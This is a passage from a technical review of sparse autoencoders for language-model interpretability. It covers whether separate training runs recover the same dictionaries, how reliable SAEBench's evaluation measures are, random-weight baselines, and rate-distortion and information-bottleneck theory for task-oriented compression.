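Limited variety in the data causes another failure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers data in which every activation is a multiple of one direction $v$. An SAE could reconstruct this data using $v$ itself, or using two vectors tilted 80 degrees to either side of $v$, whose components perpendicular to $v$ cancel when they are active together. The second reconstruction is also exact, yet each vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the true direction. Any tilt below 90 degrees would work, so infinitely many TopK SAEs with two or more active latents have zero error on such data.

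Even a correct dictionary does not guarantee correct codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different latents. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a sparse autoencoder can have the right dictionary and reconstruct its inputs exactly without recovering the true codes.

Nelson and colleagues then tested remedies by training several SAEs of each design from different starting points. AbsTopK allows negative values, so it doesn't need opposing pairs. Their multistep design penalizes overlap between vectors that are active together and uses an encoder that refines its selection five times. "Agreement" in the table is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary vectors from two runs.

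| Design | Error, synthetic data | Agreement, synthetic data | Error, Pythia-160M | Agreement, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 |
| Multistep | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

On synthetic data, better reconstruction came with better agreement. Plain TopK was at a disadvantage there because the true strengths could be negative. On activations from Pythia-160M, the design with the lowest reconstruction error had the least agreement, and the one with the highest error had the most.

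In the synthetic runs, two AbsTopK SAEs also had very similar dictionaries, but only 49% of the latents active in either one for a given input were active in both. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoders with a slower search over the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

### How far do separate training runs agree?

Researchers cannot measure recovery in a language model, but they can measure agreement between two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two such SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by dictionary vectors both produced it, with a cosine similarity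 of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs agreed less when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, although TopK was by far the best at recovering concepts in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

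Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time. Their test was more lenient because it compared only dictionary vectors, and their SAEs had half as many latents. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

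Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Many of the unstable latents responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Taken together, however, the unstable latents from each run covered much the same region of activation space as those from other runs. The SAEs seem to have learned different directions for the same region, much as a plane can be described with different pairs of axes. In a synthetic test, SAEs also found the region containing a group of true concepts but not the individual directions.

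### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Several recent studies find that reconstruction stops improving long before separate training runs produce similar dictionaries. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, against about 0.30 for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same pattern in short training runs, where similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level after reconstruction appeared to have converged.

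The amount of data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's next-token predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Yet for one type of SAE on Gemma 2, only 2% of the latents closely matched latents in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Stopping training when the error levels off could therefore produce a dictionary that another run would not reproduce.

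### Agreement and correctness

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure. This measure is useful, but runs can agree on a dictionary that is wrong. For example, if an SAE has only one latent for both "starts with S" and "short", every run that minimises the error will find the same 13-degree mixture. Ghosh and colleagues prove that separate runs converge on the same dictionary if all the best solutions share that dictionary and training reaches it, but their proof does not require the dictionary to contain the true concepts.

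Latents can also agree merely because of how they were trained. In Liu's experiment, restarting inactive latents raised the similarity between runs to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of ordinary training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. This may explain why another study found the SAEs' latents so similar across layers.

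If two runs give different dictionaries, at most one can be the unique correct list of concepts, and a researcher who has only the two SAEs cannot tell which, if either, it is. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Both dictionaries may still contain real concepts, because two SAEs can find different subsets of a model's concepts if the model has more concepts than each SAE has latents. In one of the Pythia SAEs, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

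## Do better reconstruction scores mean better concepts in real language models?

Better reconstruction scores often do not mean better concepts. In the largest public comparison of SAEs, the design that scored best on most tests of concept quality came fifth out of seven on reconstruction. However, those tests rely on stand-ins for the model's true concepts, and recent audits have found some of the stand-ins unreliable.

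### What SAEBench measures

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and one layer of the smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with an L0 between 20 and 1,000. All of them trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The benchmark has eight measures:

| Measure | Procedure |
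|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and see how well the model still predicts the next token |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Fit a probe for a labelled concept, such as a text's language, to one latent or a few |
| Absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter latent is inactive or weak and other latents carry the letter instead |
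| RAVEL | Swap latent values to change one fact about a city or person without changing others |
| Unlearning | Force latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values and test what the model still knows |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete the latents for an irrelevant concept from a biased classifier's input |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete one category's latents and compare the damage to its own probe with the damage to other probes |

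As an example of SCR, suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. On balanced data it is right 60% of the time, because it partly relies on gender. Setting the latents most associated with gender to zero raises its accuracy to 75%. If a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the SCR score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A high score means that a few latents held most of the gender information and little of the profession information.

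### Where reconstruction and the other scores diverge

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU SAEs (Gated and P-anneal are two more attempts to improve on the ReLU design). Yet in the usual range of L0, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They reported a 30–40% advantage on absorption and SCR. P-anneal SAEs also scored better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on reconstruction.

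Dictionary size had a similar effect. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design. But absorption got worse in every design (only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs), and SCR scores fell for most. Choosing the larger dictionary for its better reconstruction would therefore usually give less cleanly separated concepts.

Reconstruction still matters, however. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. However, large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best at probing with a single latent. A higher L0 improved reconstruction and also tended to improve RAVEL, TPP and absorption scores, while a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret. It seems reasonable to treat a very poor reconstruction score as a warning, and a small lead over another design as almost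 no evidence about concepts.

The Matryoshka result may not generalise. The method's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions.

### How a RAVEL edit works

RAVEL is the measure closest to a causal test because it changes what the model writes. For example, the aim might be to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken there.

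1. The experimenters run the model on text about Paris and text about Tokyo. They encode the activation at the last token of each name with the SAE.
2. They copy some of Tokyo's latent values into the code for Paris. A mask $m_i$, equal to 0 or 1 for each latent, determines which:
$$z_i' = (1-m_i)\,z_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\,z_i^{\text{Tokyo}}.$$
3. They decode $z'$, put the result back into the residual stream, and let the model complete sentences such as "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak".

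The "cause" score measures how often the target fact changes as intended, and the "isolation" score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is their average. SAEBench fits the mask on 7,000 labelled examples and tests it on 3,000 others. A supervised method that learns its own directions instead of using an SAE reaches 0.87.

An edit that changed nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, which average to about 0.5. A RAVEL score of 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than the score for changing nothing.

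### SAEs with random parts

If these measures detect learned concepts, an SAE that was prevented from learning should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary.
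- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector.

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens each time. In their main comparison, the baselines had an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for the ordinary SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The researchers conclude that current measures can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

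No single baseline achieved all of these scores, however. The explained variance and RAVEL figures come from soft-frozen SAEs, while the probing figure comes from a frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, are less favourable to the baselines:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
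| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No design with strictly frozen parts explained more than about 0.61 of the variance on this layer. The frozen decoder reached 0.57 partly because its random vectors came from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. With vectors drawn evenly from all directions, it reached 0.43. The frozen decoder's RAVEL score of 0.55 is only slightly above the score for changing nothing. Frozen encoders also did poorly on automated interpretability, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7, where chance is 0.5.

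The soft-frozen SAE is the only baseline that matches trained SAEs on RAVEL, and it can still learn a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting vector and $v$ is any concept direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, training can move the dictionary vector to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept direction has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting vector. That is correct, but it rules out only a close match, not a partial one. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be active.

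Their follow-up suggests that this freedom matters. As they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the RAVEL score fell slowly, from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. It was 0.56 with completely frozen vectors drawn in the same way. Most of the drop came from removing the last bit of movement, so learning probably accounted for much of the soft-frozen SAEs' performance.

The criticism is most convincing for sparse probing. A dictionary of random vectors scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a trained one. Karvonen and colleagues report about 0.65 for probes on raw coordinates of the same layer's activations, without an SAE. The random dictionary probably scores well because it is so large, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. With 73,728 latents and labelled data for picking the best one, some latent will match a concept fairly well by luck. The trained SAE's advantage grows a little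 when the probe can use five latents.

On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 on RAVEL and the baselines scored 0.48–0.52. All of these are close to the score for changing nothing, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether training helped. Trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen variants in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three training runs, which makes a real difference easy to miss. The baselines show that respectable scores are possible without a learned dictionary, but not that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

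### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even for untrained transformers. These transformers have learned no concepts, so their interpretable latents can't be evidence of learned concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, using TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents. They trained one set on activations from the finished model and the other on activations from the model before its first training step. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the finished model. The two sets differed much more clearly on sparse probing and SCR, and the SAEs for the untrained model did about as well as raw activation coordinates, or worse.

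A random network scrambles its input but keeps much of the information about which words are in the text, which helps explain the small gap in interpretability. Probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and still 84% accurate for the untrained one. An SAE can therefore find a latent for, say, legal vocabulary that reflects a pattern in the text and nothing that the model has learned, and this latent can easily get a high automated interpretability score.

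TPP ranked the models in the wrong order, scoring SAEs on the untrained model higher than those on the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues caution that TPP depends on the accuracy of each model's own probes and was not designed to compare different models.

### How reliable are the measures?

Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the test. If the standard deviation over the five runs is $s$, two SAEs scored once each need to differ by about $3.9\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

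| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A single run could show an improvement in TPP only if the score nearly doubled. The 0.03 gap between trained and frozen SAEs in single-latent probing is also slightly too small for that test to detect reliably, which is another reason not to conclude much from it in either direction.

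Chanin then tracked scores during training. When the tests deleted 500 latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

The last check used synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, where the true concepts are known. Across 35 SAEs, sparse probing scores rose with the quality of the dictionary, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for concepts the SAEs could be expected to represent. TPP had almost no correlation with dictionary quality at its standard setting. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 when the test deleted 10 latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with 10 latents deleted, a perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP.

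This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which they led. That leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit absorption, and could not test RAVEL or automated interpretability on synthetic data, because RAVEL requires a real language model and automated interpretability requires real text.

The audit also helps explain why researchers keep using reconstruction error. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and tested which of 34 scores could distinguish them. Only seven could, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and RAVEL's combined score. Squared error separated the SAEs most cleanly. Researchers therefore have a very precise measure of reconstruction, which they care about indirectly, while their several measures of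 what they want are noisy. The measures' rankings were moderately correlated when the SAEs were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but almost uncorrelated when the SAEs were similar (0.08).

### Does automated interpretability run the wrong way?

Mencattini and colleagues propose judging the measures by theory instead. Their tradeoff implies that tightening the limits on L0 and error cannot lower the minimum achievable polysemanticity. They use this to derive a test for pairs of SAEs. If SAE A's L0 and error are both no higher than SAE B's, and at least one is lower, a faithful measure should give A a polysemanticity score at least as high as B's.

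They applied the test to SAEBench's published scores for TopK SAEs on Gemma. Automated interpretability ordered 89% of the pairs opposite to the prediction, compared with 50% expected from a random measure. The unlearning score got 76% wrong, and sparse probing did best, with 35% wrong. For ReLU SAEs, nearly every measure disagreed with the prediction. They conclude that automated interpretability is both the most expensive measure in the suite and the most misaligned.

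That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem is about the best achievable code and the test is about individual trained SAEs. Let $P^*(R_0,D_0)$ be the lowest polysemanticity possible with an L0 of at most $R_0$ and an error of at most $D_0$. The theorem gives

$$P^*(R_A,D_A)\;\ge\;P^*(R_B,D_B).$$

The actual SAEs satisfy $P_A \ge P^*(R_A,D_A)$ and $P_B \ge P^*(R_B,D_B)$. These bounds don't determine whether $P_A$ is larger than $P_B$, because B may be far from the best code for its budget.

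For example, suppose that two perpendicular concepts are each present half the time and never together. SAE A has a clean latent for each concept, so its L0 is 1, its error is 0 and its polysemanticity is 0. SAE B trained badly, and both of its dictionary vectors point halfway between the concepts. With one latent active at a time, its L0 is also 1, but its error is 0.5 and its polysemanticity is 0.5. SAE A reconstructs better and is less polysemantic, so the true polysemanticity score would fail the test on this pair.

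The 89% also has a more ordinary explanation. For a given design and dictionary size, a lower L0 usually means a higher error, so two SAEs that share both rarely qualify as a pair. Most of the pairs presumably compare a larger dictionary with a smaller one, and SAEBench had already found that larger dictionaries score higher on automated interpretability. Hedging is also less severe in larger dictionaries, so their latents may really be less mixed in that respect. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that their audit is evidence of a mismatch and not a definitive measurement of interpretability. It agrees with Chanin's on one point, that sparse probing came out best.

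### A few latents carry much of the activity

Automated interpretability has a different weakness. It usually scores a random sample of latents and gives each equal weight, and Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this hides the latents that matter most. In their view, the purpose of a dictionary is to provide "atomic interpretable units", basic parts that an explanation can refer to without breaking them down further. They derive five requirements from this purpose: each latent should stand for one concept, no two latents should duplicate each other, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, no latent should go unused, and only a few should be active on any input.

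They measure a latent's dominance on an input $x$ by its share of the total activity,

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active ones accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on each input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. Across hundreds of SAEs, these dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. Suppose ten latents with 30% of the activity score 0.6 for interpretability and thousands of others score 0.9. The ordinary average is about 0.9, but weighting by activity lowers it to 0.81.

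Random sampling can also miss that a latent mixes several concepts. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A small random test set will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would pass.

Weighting by dominance is sensible for explaining a typical activation, since misreading a dominant latent distorts a large part of the explanation. But a latent's share of activity does not measure its effect on the output, and a latent for a rare safety-relevant concept would get almost no weight. Zhang and Wang accept that meeting their five requirements does not show that the model's later layers use a latent. They also found that sparser SAEs tend to have more dominant latents, which held in GPT-2 for 17 of the 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. A lower L0 may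 therefore partly reflect a few broad latents accounting for more of the activity, rather than a finer division into concepts.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Most SAEBench measures test how well an SAE handles concepts that people have already labelled. Simpler methods are often better for that job. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with logistic regression on the activations. They chose conditions that should have favoured SAEs, including few labelled examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. If a single latent already matches the concept, a probe should need little data to find it, and wrong labels or unfamiliar data should affect it little. But Chanin reports that the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in all three conditions. This agrees with what Google DeepMind's team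 found when it probed for harmful intent. Simple baselines have also beaten SAEs at steering a model's output.

Information theory gives one reason to expect this. The code is computed from the activation, so it cannot contain more information about a concept $y$ than the activation does:

$$I(y;f(x))\;\le\;I(y;x).$$

An SAE can help a probe only by putting the information in a more convenient form, and that advantage has to outweigh the information lost in reconstruction. When labels are available, logistic regression can find a convenient direction without the SAE.

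Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because SAEs are good tools for discovering unknown concepts but poor ones for acting on known concepts. A probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples first, whereas an SAE can turn up a concept nobody had thought to look for. This view fits the probing evidence fairly well, and it means that losing to logistic regression is no reason to stop using SAEs for exploration.

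The reply still does not make reconstruction a good score, because an SAE used for discovery needs to find concepts that are rare or have low variance, which squared error tends to neglect. The reply also makes the controls more important, because a researcher who browses the latents of an SAE trained on a random transformer will find readable ones. Some of these may be real discoveries about the text, but they would not show what the model has learned.

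## Does it help to measure error on a task instead of on the activation?

Measuring error on a task changes which information the best code keeps, and it can save many bits. But it does not make the parts of the code easier to interpret, and someone has to choose the task in advance.

### Error on a variable the encoder cannot see

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a user's request is harmful. The encoder sees only the activation $X$, while the variable of interest, $Y$, is hidden. Indirect rate-distortion theory, which dates from the 1960s, gives the smallest rate at which a receiver can produce an answer $\hat Y$ with an average error of at most $D$:

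$$R_{\text{ind}}(D)=\min_{p(\hat y\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb E[d(Y,\hat Y)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat Y).$$

This is Shannon's function with one change: the distortion compares the answer with $Y$, so the receiver never has to rebuild the activation.

The encoder cannot measure this error, but it can work out the error to expect from each answer:

$$\hat d(x,\hat y)=\mathbb E\big[d(Y,\hat y)\mid X=x\big].$$

If an activation implies an 80% chance that the request is harmful, the answer "harmful" has an expected error of 0.2 and "harmless" has an expected error of 0.8. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1980 that using this expected error, $\hat d$, as the distortion turns the indirect problem into an ordinary one, a result that *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (2025) restates. Building the encoder requires knowing how $Y$ depends on $X$.

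### Compress first or estimate first?

Enttsel and Corlay (2026), in *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding*, compare two practical strategies. In compress-and-estimate, the sender compresses $X$ to keep its reconstruction accurate, and the receiver estimates $Y$ from the reconstruction. In estimate-and-compress, the sender estimates $Y$ first and compresses only the estimate. The rates for a given error in $Y$ satisfy

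$$R_Y(D)\;\le\;R_{\text{ind}}(D)\;\le\;\min\{R_{\text{CE}}(D),\,R_{\text{EC}}(D)\},$$

where $R_{\text{CE}}$ and $R_{\text{EC}}$ belong to the two strategies and $R_Y$ is the rate for a sender who sees $Y$ directly. Neither strategy can beat $R_{\text{ind}}$, because each is just one way of getting from $X$ to $\hat Y$.

The earlier example with two Gaussian components shows how large the difference can be. The components had variances of 4 and 0.25, and only the sign of the second mattered. A sender who compresses first, using reverse water-filling, spends 2 bits on the first component before spending any on the second.

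| Signs correct | Bits, compressing first | Bits, estimating first |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 4 | 0.35 |
| 92% | 6 | 0.60 |
| 100% | no finite number | 1 |

Compressing first is not always wasteful. Song, Rini and colleagues (2017), in *Compress-and-Estimate Source Coding for a Vector Gaussian Source*, studied Gaussian signals measured with equal noise in every direction. At low rates, the two strategies did equally well because both describe only the direction with the most variance, which in this setting also has the most signal. At higher rates, the sender who compresses first may use bits on directions that contain only noise, which the other sender never does. The gap in error between the strategies eventually shrinks, and its upper bound falls by a factor of four for each extra bit per measured dimension. In the two-component example, by contrast, the direction with the most variance is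 irrelevant, so compressing first does badly even at low rates.

For squared error, estimating first is optimal. Whatever code the sender uses, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\lVert Y-\hat Y\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert Y-\mathbb E[Y\mid X]\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert \mathbb E[Y\mid X]-\hat Y\rVert^2 .$$

The first part comes from the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when $X$ is known, so no code can reduce it. The second part is the ordinary squared error in transmitting $\mathbb E[Y\mid X]$, the best estimate of $Y$ from $X$.

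For yes-or-no answers, estimating the answer before compressing it can waste bits, because the estimate omits how certain the sender is. Suppose half of the activations determine $Y$ exactly and the other half allow only a guess that is right 60% of the time, with "yes" and "no" equally common in both halves. To reach an error rate of 25%, a sender who compresses the best guesses needs about 0.59 bits per activation. A code that concentrates on the clear cases and leaves the others to chance needs only 0.50. Enttsel and Corlay show the same effect with two overlapping Gaussian distributions, where neither strategy reaches the optimum.

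An SAE trained on reconstruction compresses first. Its standard loss, restated in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), measures error only on the activation. A researcher describes the latents or fits a readout for some $Y$ only after training. In *Compress-and-Estimate and the Shannon Risk*, Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2016) justify this order by saying that the future use is often unknown. People give the same reason for using squared error in SAEs.

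Some SAEs are trained on both activation error and task error. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE for a decision-making agent. The SAE's loss includes the error in predicting the agent's action scores from the SAE's latents. Deshpande's readout-preserving SAEs and SAEs trained on a model's output also add a second kind of error to the loss.

*An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) analyses codes that must keep the errors in $X$ and $Y$ within separate limits. At a fixed rate, there is a tradeoff between the two errors for the best codes. Deshpande's SAEs nevertheless improved readouts without worsening reconstruction. This is possible if the ordinary SAEs were short of the theoretical limit, leaving room to improve both.

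Estimating $Y$ first also requires a capable encoder. Enttsel and Corlay found that a leading method for compressing images for classification used far more bits than their bounds. They attribute most of the gap to the sender's limited computation. Their bounds assume that the sender runs a complete 45 MB classifier, while the method's two versions ran only 28 MB and 12 MB of it before compressing. If the language model computes $Y$ over many later layers, an SAE's single encoding step may be unable to estimate it well, even with the right loss.

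### The information bottleneck

Indirect rate-distortion theory still requires a distortion measure for $Y$. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed asking only how much information the code keeps about $Y$, which they call the relevance variable. For a speech recording, $Y$ might be the transcript, which takes far fewer bits than the sound wave. If $Z$ is the code, the objective is to minimise

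$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the rate, the second rewards information about $Y$, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between them.

A distortion measure emerges from this objective without anyone choosing it. Because the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, the information about $Y$ lost in compression is

$$I(X;Y)-I(Z;Y)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid z)}\right].$$

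$I(X;Y)$ is the average of $\log_2\,[p(y\mid x)/p(y)]$, and $I(Z;Y)$ is the average of $\log_2\,[p(y\mid z)/p(y)]$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $p(y)$ and leaves the average of $\log_2\,[p(y\mid x)/p(y\mid z)]$. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p(y\mid x)$ to $p(y\mid z)$, averaged over activations and their codes. It measures how much worse predictions of $Y$ are from the code $Z$ than from the original activation $X$.

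The data fix $I(X;Y)$, so minimising the bottleneck objective is the same as minimising

$$I(X;Z)+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y\mid z)\big)\big],$$

which has the form of an ordinary rate-distortion problem. As Enttsel and Corlay note, it is an indirect problem with logarithmic loss, in which the receiver gives a probability for each value of $Y$ and pays $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the true one.

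For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to be (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) or (−3, −1), and the answer to some question is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the second number is 1 and 0.1 if it is −1. A one-bit code can keep the sign of either number, but not both.

| Sign kept | Squared error | Explained variance | Information about the answer | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
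| First number | 1 | 90% | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Second number | 9 | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The first code has the lower squared error, but the second does better under the bottleneck. The bottleneck does not penalise merging (3, 1) with (−3, 1), however far apart they are, because both points lead to the same prediction.

Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal code satisfies

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z)}{N(x,\beta)}\,\exp\!\big[-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y\mid z)\big)\big],$$

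where $N$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the divergence is in nats. Each activation is most likely to receive a common code value whose prediction of $Y$ is close to its own. But that prediction depends in turn on which activations share the code value. The method therefore updates $p(z\mid x)$, $p(z)$ and $p(y\mid z)$ in turn until they agree.

### Many tasks at once

A single relevance variable is too narrow for someone who expects to ask several questions. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) consider every task whose answer stays the same under certain changes to the input. If the changes are small rotations of an image, these tasks include deciding whether it shows a dog, but not whether the camera was level.

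Call two inputs equivalent if they differ only by such a change, and let $M(X)$ be a label that is the same for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent. Dubois and colleagues proved that the fewest bits that keep the loss in predictive performance to at most $\delta$ on every task in the family is

$$\text{Rate}(\delta)=H[M(X)]-\delta$$

for $\delta$ below $H[M(X)]$, and zero otherwise. Here $H$ is entropy, the loss is logarithmic, and $M(X)$ must have countably many values and finite entropy. Lossless prediction, with $\delta=0$, therefore needs $H[M(X)]$ bits. The reason is that predicting $M(X)$ is itself one of the tasks, and the hardest. A code that allows perfect prediction of $M(X)$ contains everything the other tasks need, and any code with less information fails at that one.

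Coin flips make the saving concrete. Recording 100 fair flips exactly takes 100 bits. If every question of interest ignores the order of the flips, $M(X)$ is the number of heads. That number follows a binomial distribution with a variance of 25, so its entropy is about

$$\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\times 25)\approx 4.4\text{ bits}.$$

Someone with the 4.4-bit code can always tell whether there were more heads than tails. But if there were 50 heads, the code doesn't help them guess whether the first flip was heads.

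In 2021, Dubois and colleagues applied the idea to images with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. They treated a picture and its caption as equivalent, reasoning that a detailed caption contains enough information for most classification tasks. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a compressor for its internal representation.

On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the code took about 1,350 bits per image, compared with 1.49 million for the JPEG files. A classifier using the code was right 76.3% of the time, and a supervised model given the original images was right 76.1% of the time. Most of the reduction in size came from CLIP's representation, which took only 15,200 bits before the added compression. On images of biological tissue, however, compressing the representation lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%.

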